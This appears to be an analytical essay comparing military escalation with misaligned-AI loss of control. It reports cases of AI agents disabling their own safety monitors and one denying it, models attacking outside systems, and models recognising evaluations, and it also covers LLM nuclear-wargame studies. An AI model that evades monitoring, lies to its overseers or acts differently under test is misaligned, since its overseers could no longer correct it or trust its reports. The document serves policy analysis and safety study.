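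OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, but suggested it could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not class the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

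After these cases, there is less reason to rely on ordinary monitoring than there was before October. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public log, scores cases by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it tried to hide this. By June it listed 25 incidents with elements of both, including five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all.

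OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its monitor and denied doing so. A lower rate of misbehaviour may not mean fewer incidents if companies give the improved model more work and wider access.

### Which incidents count as loss of control

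None of these incidents was a loss of control as the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report define it, because both require that control be impossible or very hard to regain. Two of the four Claude incidents ended when the session reached its length limit. In the third, a model that Anthropic uses for internal research stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In the fourth, Opus 4.7 stopped when the outside company's system no longer responded. OpenAI could still stop its agents.

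The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold, because its definition covers "risks from" people losing reliable control of a model. The rest of the definition, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, lists possible sources of such risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. An agent that removes its monitor and denies doing so shows at least one of these, although the company remains in charge. The code asks developers to manage risks before control is lost, so including early signs makes sense.

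California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control of such a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

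| Incident | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 in outside systems | No; the run ended at its time limit | Arguably, as a sign of the risk | No; nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no concealment |
| OpenAI agent that removed its monitor | No; the company could still stop it | Yes, as a sign of the risk | Only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
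| The ministry's runaway planner (invented) | Probably, if getting it back is costly enough | Yes | Not as loss of control unless someone is hurt |

SB 53's item on deception concerns deception of the developer, so a system that lied only to its customers could fall outside it. The planner, for example, deceives the auditors of the ministry, which is its user.

The definitions also differ on whether loss of control is bad in itself. Barrett and colleagues describe a view on which losing control of an AI system is a harm whatever follows, while SB 53's loss-of-control item requires an injury. This makes incident counts hard to compare, since one country could report dozens in a year and another none on the same facts.

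Companies use their own definitions. Chin and colleagues note that xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of AI risk and measures tendencies, such as deception, that might make it worse. Meta's examples include a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Much like the list in the EU code, these are warning signs, so a poor score on them does not mean that anyone has lost control.

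### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that nobody has shown a current AI system to have a stable goal, and much of the evidence above supports them. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about its situation, and a reminder to respect its limits lost much of its effect within three turns. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of setting, because the same model may reason about graders in coding tasks but ignore them in conversation. A system this inconsistent seems unlikely to sustain a long struggle against human control.

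One reply is that the argument does not need a permanent goal, because a goal that lasts for one run can do harm if the run lasts 34 hours and the system has real access. The late o3 snapshot also leaned towards its grader across several different tests, which is some evidence of a general tendency. This reply works for serious but containable incidents, but less well for permanent loss of control, which would probably require a system, or many copies of one, to keep working towards the same end for months while people tried to stop it. No study described here has observed such persistence.

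Another objection is that the evidence comes from contrived tests. Højmark and colleagues planted false beliefs in models that had not had safety training. In Anthropic's simulation, an automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. In further simulations with 14 models from six companies, Anthropic separates cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against instructions from those in which it obeys a harmful request. Any test that mixes the two will overstate misalignment.

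Part of this objection doesn't apply to the real incidents. Nobody staged the events of October, which happened while OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary coding work. The Claude incidents involved real companies, although the models had been told to hack something, an instruction few users will ever give. Tests can also make models look better than they are, because Højmark and colleagues found that a model may notice a test and choose the answer its testers favour. Contrived tests may therefore overstate some dangers and understate others, and nobody yet knows how to correct for both.

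Over-persistence, which OpenAI itself suggested, is the simplest explanation of the incidents. It holds that the agents were only trying to finish the job and treated a safeguard as one more obstacle. This fits most of the facts. Opus 4.7 stopped when an operator forbade the attack, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. If the explanation is right, clearer instructions and better training should help.

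One can reply that breaking restrictions to finish a task is an early form of the behaviour the third premise describes. Under that premise, safeguards get in the way of almost any goal, including an assigned one, so an agent needs no hidden ambition to work around them. An agent that disables a monitor to complete a routine migration seems to support this. On this reading, over-persistence describes misalignment rather than offering an alternative explanation.

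The two sides expect different things from more capable systems. If models misbehave only because they try too hard to complete a task, the misbehaviour should end with the task, and a clear prohibition should stop it. If they are acquiring goals that outlast a task, they should sometimes break rules when doing so does not help with the assignment, or conceal things after the work is finished. The second OpenAI agent's false denial comes closest to such concealment, but it may have been a simple error of the kind language models often make when they summarise their own work. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and the results should help to distinguish the two explanations.

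## Cases where both kinds of loss of control are present

A single event can involve both escalation and misalignment. In a crisis, a president might take advice from a model that pursues something the president does not want, or an army that is losing a war might give control of its drones to a system it barely understands. None of the incidents described so far involved both, but researchers have simulated parts of such an event and debated the rest.

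### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model govern eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a copy could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences. The prompt told the copies that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

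Payne (2026) tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London. It put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action. They could bluff by choosing an action that did not match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder like Kahn's, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and showed the change only to the side that had made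 the choice.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's move from a lower level and once because Gemini chose it. Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded ground, even when it was losing badly.

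The 95% figure is easy to overinterpret. Payne counted every action from a certain rung upwards, and two of the higher rungs are threats, so a game could count even if no weapon went off. The count also includes levels that a side reached by accident. The figure is also per game, and games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one instance. A chance of about 9% per decision would produce the 95%.

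In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recommend nuclear use in a single answer. Benjamin Jensen also ran the 2023 CSIS games, and CSIS worked with Scale AI on this benchmark. The team wrote 76 escalation scenarios, placed real nuclear-armed states in them, and asked eight models to recommend one of five courses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, while nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

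| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five | Three | Eight |
| Situation | Eight invented countries, 14 turns | Two invented nuclear powers, up to 40 turns | One multiple-choice question about a real state |
| Measure | Severity of each action | Highest level reached in a game | Share of answers |
| Nuclear use | Rare | 95% of games reached the tactical level | Under 2% of answers |

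Both of the newer studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use when asked a single question, but it reached the tactical level in every game with a deadline. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the situation.

### A goal, an imitation or the rules of the game

Payne's rules explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both armies, but deaths did not affect who won. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another followed a mention of the nuclear taboo with the claim that a government facing destruction must consider every option, so a model that escalated was roughly following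 its instructions.

The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because models that faced the same rules behaved differently. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level only 17% of the time and lost to every other model it played. It also played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

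Some of the behaviour looks like imitation of text. Payne points out that the models' training data includes Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Gemini said it deliberately used its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, which Payne takes as evidence that it was cultivating a madman's reputation, but the quoted phrase comes from the profile of the leader Gemini was playing. In the benchmark, 31% of answers across the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may partly follow real doctrine. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. This fits imitation better than a settled wish to win, which should not depend on the language, because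 what people have written about nuclear weapons surely varies between languages.

Small changes to the set-up can also change how a model behaves. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm scenario from 2024 with one small model that had little safety training. When they asked it to write private notes on de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its output, with no new instruction, cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one model and ten runs per condition are weak support for that conclusion. A model that responds quickly to instructions may also still be misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 responded to clear instructions too, and Anthropic still judged it misaligned.

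The models in Payne's games had a goal in the sense used here, because they forecast, bluffed and changed tactics in order to win, but the game gave them that goal. GPT-5.2's restraint, which made nuclear war less likely, is a better candidate for a goal that nobody assigned. The model kept avoiding escalation even after recognising in its notes that it was losing, and even under a deadline it never chose the top rung itself. Payne suspects that this restraint comes from training on human feedback, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

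A modified game, with rules that punish nuclear use and a prompt that discourages it, would help settle the question. If models still used nuclear weapons, imitation or an unintended goal would become a much more plausible explanation.

For now, these studies mostly provide evidence of an operational danger, in which an official gives a model a crisis and a measure of success, then trusts the answer. The model may also answer the same question differently each time. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24%, a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations, which an adviser who asked only once would not discover. Some misalignment is also present, because holding territory is not the same as achieving what a government wants. Wiener warned of the same gap in 1960. But nobody in these experiments lost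 the ability to correct or stop a model.

### Misaligned models in military use

CNAS's *Off Target*, a working paper from March 2026, urges the armed forces to treat misalignment and unreliability as different problems. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot battery at Dhahran stopped it from intercepting an Iraqi missile, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can trace a fault like that through the code, but they cannot do the same with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from up to trillions of learned numbers. Improving a misaligned network may also make matters worse, because a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets will get better at finding them. A misaligned network can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. In an example CNAS gives, people trained a robotic arm to grasp an object by watching it through a camera and approving its attempts. The arm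 learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

CNAS also suggests that a system trained for tactical success might learn to disregard strategic stability. Suppose a planning system has learned in exercises that destroying radars wins battles. In a real crisis it recommends a strike on radars that also warn the enemy of nuclear attack. The staff approve the plan because the system's plans have always worked, and the enemy concludes that a disarming strike is coming. Posen feared much the same sequence in 1982, with human planners. In the AI case, the learned objective is misaligned, the staff show automation bias, and the enemy's reaction is inadvertent escalation. This is an operational loss of control with misalignment among its causes, not misaligned-AI loss of control, because the staff could still switch the system off.

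According to CNAS, misalignment may be more likely in military use than elsewhere. War produces situations that models were not trained on, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Training data also contains many stories about military machines turning on their makers, and there is some evidence that such stories influence models. Developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military system may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help kill people, without treating its own side the same way.

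These are concerns more than findings. CNAS says there has been only limited research on whether military settings change a model's tendency to misbehave. In March it also observed that misbehaviour had been worse in experiments than in deployed systems, but incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic later in the year have made that less reassuring. Testing may not settle the matter. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, against less than 10% for its predecessor. An army therefore could not be sure whether a weapon had passed its trials only because it recognised them as tests.

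CNAS therefore recommends exercises in which a red team acts as a misaligned model, with the access such a model would have, and looks for ways past the controls. It also advises agencies to buy models from at least two independent developers, so that a flaw in one family of models cannot affect every system and one developer's model can check another's.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

CNAS attributes the early 2026 confrontation between the Pentagon and Anthropic partly to different views on how to handle reliability and alignment in military systems. The better-known disagreement was over terms of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon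 designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

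"Control" in this argument means a supplier's influence over software that an army depends on. The government's concern didn't require a system to pursue an unintended goal or a crisis to escalate beyond anyone's control. The closest case in the earlier table is the captured weapon, with the manufacturer in place of the enemy. The remedies are also different: a contract, a second supplier, or a copy of the model that the government runs itself.

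Both dangers are still relevant. Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons would have been an operational safeguard, since it would have kept a person in the decision to fire. And a developer that can correct a misaligned model after delivery can use the same access to alter or withdraw it against the customer's wishes. A government that cuts off that access no longer has to fear that a company will disable its weapons during a war, but it must then find and fix any misalignment itself, with expertise that CNAS thinks it still has to build.

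The word "alignment" has no single agreed meaning here. The Pentagon's lexicon, as CNAS quotes it, defines alignment by whether models "represent human preferences or values". CNAS uses the word to mean that systems pursue the objectives their operators intend. A model that refused a commander's order on moral grounds might be aligned in the Pentagon's sense and misaligned in CNAS's narrower sense.

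### One system and a large share of the force

Torges (2026) begins *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, by noting that soldiers have a little room to disobey. A unit can question an order that makes no sense on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Soldiers therefore do not automatically follow a bad order from the top.

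Automation removes that room one layer of command at a time. A single pilot already directs several drones in the American "loyal wingman" programmes, in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead machine that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among the others. The process could in principle continue until one person commands a wholly automated force, but it has not gone far. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that by 2025 Ukrainian operators could designate a target and let a group of drones coordinate the strike, but that nobody has yet observed swarms in operation that choose and attack targets without any human input.

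Torges argues that the risk depends on how few controllers command enough of the force to decide the outcome. Suppose a coup needs 600 of an army's 1,000 units, and each controller has a 1% chance of being subverted.

| Who controls the 1,000 units | Controllers a plot must turn | Chance if they fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| 20 officers with 50 units each | 12 | Less than one in a billion billion |
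| Two AI systems with 500 units each | 2 | One in 10,000 |
| One AI system | 1 | One in 100 |

The numbers are invented, and the top row makes human officers look safer than they are. Officers talk to one another and sometimes stage coups together, so their failures are not independent. But the failures of AI systems can be much more closely linked. If 20 systems are copies of one model with one flaw, whatever turns the first may turn them all, and the chance is back to one in 100. CNAS recommends more than one developer for the same reason.

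A hacker could exploit such a network, as could an insider planning a coup or a misaligned system within it. By the questions used earlier, the hacker and the insider resemble the captured weapon, because the machines obey whoever has seized command. If a misaligned system turns the force against its government and nobody can stop it, that is misaligned-AI loss of control. If a mistaken order spreads through the network before anyone can recall it, that is operational loss of control. All of these do more harm in the automated army than in the old one.

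Torges draws on nuclear command for safeguards. Authentication would ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment would limit how much of the force any one system can reach. A check on the orders would require more than one person to approve using the force, or let the machines refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. He expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, which protect their control, and to resist a check on their orders.

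Authentication would do less against a misaligned system than against a hacker, because a coordinator that the army has put in charge already holds valid codes, as the ministry's runaway planner did. Refusal is an even harder problem. The ability to refuse orders would help against a coup, where the danger is that machines are too obedient, but a misaligned machine could abuse the discretion to decide which orders are lawful. Torges's narrow criteria are meant to keep the benefit while limiting that risk, and would work only if engineers could make the machines apply them as written. Containment has no such drawback, which makes it the strongest of his proposals for both dangers.

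### War as a cause of misaligned-AI loss of control

Armies may build such networks because they feel they have no choice. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and fights with armed groups, matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe, or whether the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They examine three hypotheses: that smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, that they raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they raise the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI.

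The hypothesis about great-power war is mostly about operational loss of control. Great powers back opposite sides in a smaller war, for example, and autonomous systems and shorter decision times make it harder for them to restrain their clients. The hypothesis about loss of control concerns misaligned systems, and Kempkey and colleagues give three ways in which a war could make things worse:

- *Pressure to deploy.* A government short of time or soldiers fields a capable system before anyone has made it safe.
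- *Wider access.* A state worn down by a long war lets AI systems take over intelligence or administration from staff it no longer has, so a misaligned system would start with information and authority.
- *Harder detection.* In the confusion, people may not see that a system is misbehaving, may blame the wrong party, or may be unable to step in.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their hypotheses and decline to put numbers on it, because numbers would suggest a precision they do not have. There are reasons to doubt each pathway. Armies under pressure still want weapons that behave predictably. AI that assists officials instead of replacing them could leave oversight as good as before or better, and AI-enabled monitoring might make misbehaviour easier to see. The hypothesis also depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining systems capable enough to be dangerous.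 They did not estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot say whether the factor of ten holds. They treat the link to loss of control as a research priority, not a finding.

Other support for the deployment pathway is mostly assertion. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rapid militarisation of general-purpose models encourages premature deployment, especially in classified settings, but does not measure this effect. The most telling evidence is a sentence in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, that knowingly accepts alignment risk for the sake of speed: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

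The Pentagon published that strategy about seven weeks before the war with Iran began, so rivalry alone can create the pressure. Commerce can also create it, as Anthropic's decision to leave some safety training out of Mythos 5 suggests. War may well add to these pressures, but nobody has shown by how much.

A misaligned system can also lead to a military crisis. In RAND's 2025 exercises, players had to consider an assertive response to China before they knew that rogue AI agents were behind an attack on Los Angeles. If they had acted on their suspicion of China, a misaligned system would have started an escalation that neither government had sought.

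### Separate, additive or linked

Because the two risks have separate mechanisms, solving the alignment problem would not make the border battle less likely, and even a perfect hotline would not stop the ministry's planner.

Adding the two risks together overstates the chance that at least one occurs, because some events involve both. The correct figure is the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both occur. If the radar-hunting planner started a war, for example, one analyst could record it as a failure of alignment and another as a failure of crisis management, and a total that included both records would count the war twice.

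The risks are also causally linked. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a major war in some decade is 10%, and the chance of a serious misaligned-AI loss of control is 2% without a war and 6% with one. The overall chance of losing control is then 2.4%. Preventing every war would reduce it to 2%, removing only a sixth of the risk. In this example, preventing war would help with AI safety but would not replace work on the systems themselves. The share removed would be much larger if war were more likely or had a stronger effect, and current evidence doesn't establish either the likelihood or the effect.

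The link through automation is easier to act on because people do not have to agree on how likely misalignment is. Limiting how much of an army one system can command reduces the damage from both mistaken orders and misaligned systems.

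## What security writers endorsed when they warned of losing control

If security writers have confused military escalation with misaligned systems, their warnings about one danger should include a remedy or evidence that belongs to the other.

### Danzig and Scharre in 2018

Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, predicted in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the American national security establishment would on a number of occasions "lose control of what it creates". He argued that the armed forces want better technology than their rivals partly because superiority deters attack, but that it cannot deter accidents. Rivals also copy new technology quickly and may spend less on safety. As the number of complex systems in contact grows, more goes wrong, so the pursuit of superiority itself increases the risk. He thought nobody could reliably estimate or eliminate this risk.

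Danzig warned of an operational risk that is not limited to AI. He expected trouble to come from accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. An accident can happen without the machine having a goal, and sabotage serves a person's goal. Only "emergent effects" could include misalignment, since the term covers whatever complex systems do that their designers did not foresee. But Danzig applied the same list to synthetic biology, and his examples of what others might release by accident include pathogens and radiation as well as AI.

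Danzig found that keeping humans in the loop was of "little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, explains why. Pilots and missile crews see the enemy through screens, so the machine that proposes an action also supplies their reasons for approving it. In one example, a cyber defence system attributes a North Korean attack on the electricity grid to Russia, so the person deciding whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country. A similar concern prompted a study of nuclear security by NTI (2025), which interviewed 32 experts. Its advisers feared that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" if AI made the information people rely on less trustworthy.

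The Breaking Defense article calls a hostile military AI, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, "just one extreme case" and reports that Danzig considered simple error far more likely. He therefore accepted that a system could turn on its makers, but his argument does not depend on this. His remedies also apply to errors. He wanted designers to plan for failure, outside teams to look for flaws, and rivals to share reporting systems and contingency plans. He also suggested built-in off switches like the one that shut down Stuxnet, the cyberweapon used against Iran's nuclear programme, after a set time.

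A timer of that kind works if the software does not interfere with it. Danzig pointed out in the same interview that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can copy itself and change its own controlling code. That is a good reason to expect the off switch to fail against a capable misaligned system, though he did not draw that conclusion.

Paul Scharre's book from the same year, *Army of None* (2018), treats the two dangers separately. Scharre uses Petrov's false alarm to explain his main worry. In his telling, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Scharre says a machine in Petrov's place would have done what its programmers told it to do, without understanding the consequences. Here Scharre fears a machine that obeys, which is nearly the opposite of misalignment.

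He discusses machines more intelligent than people in a separate chapter, named after Elon Musk's remark that building AI is like "summoning the demon". It is in the part of the book called "Flash War", after chapters on algorithms fighting one another and on cyber operations. A reader who saw only the table of contents could easily take superintelligence for the last stage of a flash war.

### The statements of 2023

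Four public warnings in 2023 reached far more people than either book. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders. The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in July. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain.

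| Warning | Wording that suits both readings | As a warning about crises | As a warning about misalignment | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | "loss of control of our civilization" | Events move faster than governments can respond | Nonhuman minds outsmart and replace people | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement | Nuclear war appears beside AI | AI might help to start a nuclear war | AI might be as deadly as a nuclear war | That governments make it a priority |
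| Security Council debate | Human control | Control over weapons | Control over superintelligence | Among other things, a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control" | Error or misplaced trust | The next words are "relating to alignment with human intent" | Shared research and testing |

The pause letter's remedy, halting the training of large language models, shows what the letter meant by losing control. A halt would not affect the air defences in the border battle, which could run on fixed rules. The signatories were mostly asking for time to make powerful models safe. Some may have had other worries, since the letter also mentions propaganda, lost jobs and decisions that unelected technology leaders should not make alone.

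The extinction statement is harder to interpret because it includes neither a mechanism nor a remedy. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison concerns the size of the risk and leaves open whether AI would cause a nuclear war. A specialist in early warning and a researcher on deceptive models could both sign it without agreeing on anything else about AI.

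Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the sentence that October and added the mechanism it lacked. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned first of terrorists and criminals using AI, and then of humanity losing control of AI completely through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He placed this loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it. So Sunak meant losing control to misaligned AI, or something close to it, and thought it improbable. Some signatories thought it much more likely.

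At the Security Council, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the same meeting that AI might eventually cause human extinction, and asked that people always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. A speech can include both ideas without confusing them, but a summary saying that speakers "called for human control of AI" would combine them.

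The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to a definition. It discusses highly capable general-purpose models and ties "unintended issues of control" to alignment in the same sentence, so the phrase does not mainly refer to military cases such as an air-defence crew short of time.

British officials continued to use wording that suits either reading. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes a speech by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it might cause. Such unintended harm could come from a false alarm or from the ministry's runaway planner, which acts only to keep its readiness figures high.

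### Five papers on the race to AGI

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND asked six scholars how a race between states towards AGI would affect peace. The resulting papers appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors did not impose a definition of AGI, so the papers also show what each scholar thinks the danger is.

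Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, separates the two dangers most clearly. He lists a flash war, a preemptive war, a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack by people using AI, and loss of human control over a frontier AI system, and calls them "quite different". His account of the last is almost exactly loss of control to misaligned AI. He argues that building systems that know what people want is getting easier, but making them care about it remains harder. A system with a different goal might copy itself out of its network to pursue that goal without interference.

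Brundage sees competition as a shared cause of the four crises. Companies and states that fear falling behind cut corners on safety, he argues, and the pace of change leaves little time to prevent a crisis. But he doesn't use evidence for one crisis as evidence for another.

His remedies do treat the two dangers together. He wants common safety standards, ways to verify compliance, and rewards or penalties for states and companies. Under the heading of human oversight, he writes that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI systems entirely, and he counts existing norms of human judgment over the use of force as early steps. Those norms, which include the Biden–Xi statement, limit what commanders may delegate to machines. They are progress on the operational danger, but on misaligned systems they show at most that the two governments can agree on something.

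In extreme cases, Brundage would also let a coalition threaten military action against a state whose AI work endangered everyone else. He admits that this looks close to the preemptive war he warns about, but argues that it differs because the coalition would be enforcing published standards. The target could still see the enforcement as an attack and retaliate, so a remedy for misaligned AI could cause an operational loss of control.

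Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view on speed. She thinks the danger lies in a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have and may assume the worst. In her view, AGI that arrived quickly and fairly openly could help leaders simulate crises and understand how the other side would see a move. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

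Kreps's paper uses the word "misaligned" to describe companies. She fears escalation set off by "misaligned corporate actions", meaning actions by firms whose incentives differ from their governments'. The machine failure she discusses is hallucination, in which misleading statistical associations cause a model to produce a false statement. If officials trust such an output and others build on it, they could escalate by mistake. She proposes that armed forces keep records of known failures, as they do for aircraft maintenance. All of this concerns the operational danger. Her paper does little to address the suspicion that AGI might have aims of its own, and a reader who already holds that suspicion would find her proposal to use AGI as a shared adviser on crises alarming.

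### What Fearon left out

James Fearon, also a political scientist, argues that AGI will not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that no state can safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To undo it, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The rival could also make each step harder by adding decoys or by choosing its plans with a coin toss in a private room, which even a superintelligent computer couldn't predict without seeing the coin.

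Fearon objects to arguments in which AGI can do anything that physics allows. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If people can answer every defence by imagining a new power for AGI, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, and racing to acquire such powers would make no sense. But he writes that he is not sure what could be done about an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear force.

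Fearon takes his list of dangers from an earlier RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, which names five hard problems that AGI might pose. One is the emergence of artificial entities with their own agency that threaten global security. Fearon writes that he does not have "considered views" on that problem. He concentrates on whether AGI would give one state decisive weapons, and expects more harm from terrorists with biological weapons and from propaganda that destroys trust.

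Fearon asks what an AGI would let "its master" do, and the limits he describes on first strikes apply whoever controls it. They don't cover a system that its own side can no longer control, because such a system could do great harm without defeating anyone's nuclear forces. Citing him as evidence that fears of misaligned AI are exaggerated overstates his argument.

The editors come close to doing this themselves. They write that, according to Fearon, the worst-case impacts of AGI are "potentially overstated", without mentioning that he offers no view on misaligned AI. Their summary reduces Brundage's four crises to "catastrophic accidents, misuse, or violent conflict", and neither it nor their longer introduction mentions his loss-of-control case. An official who read only the opening pages would think the volume was about rivalry, terrorism and war, and would not know that one contributor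 had described misaligned AI at length and another had set it aside. The editors also use "The Problem of Control" as a heading for ways to manage the race between states, not for the question of whether people can direct a machine.

Fearon writes that a state worried about its deterrent could isolate its weapons from networks, hide nuclear devices in a rival's country, or program missiles to need no further contact after launch. The last step would prevent intruders from hijacking the missiles, but it would also prevent commanders from redirecting them. Fearon calls it dangerous and refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which nobody can switch off an automatic doomsday machine. Fear of an AI-equipped rival could thus lead a government to give up control of its own forces.

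The other two papers deal with relations between states. According to the editors, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong, and examines how a state could avert attacks on its AGI projects. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. That might calm rivals, but correctly labelling a misaligned military system would not fix its misalignment.

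### The warning indicators

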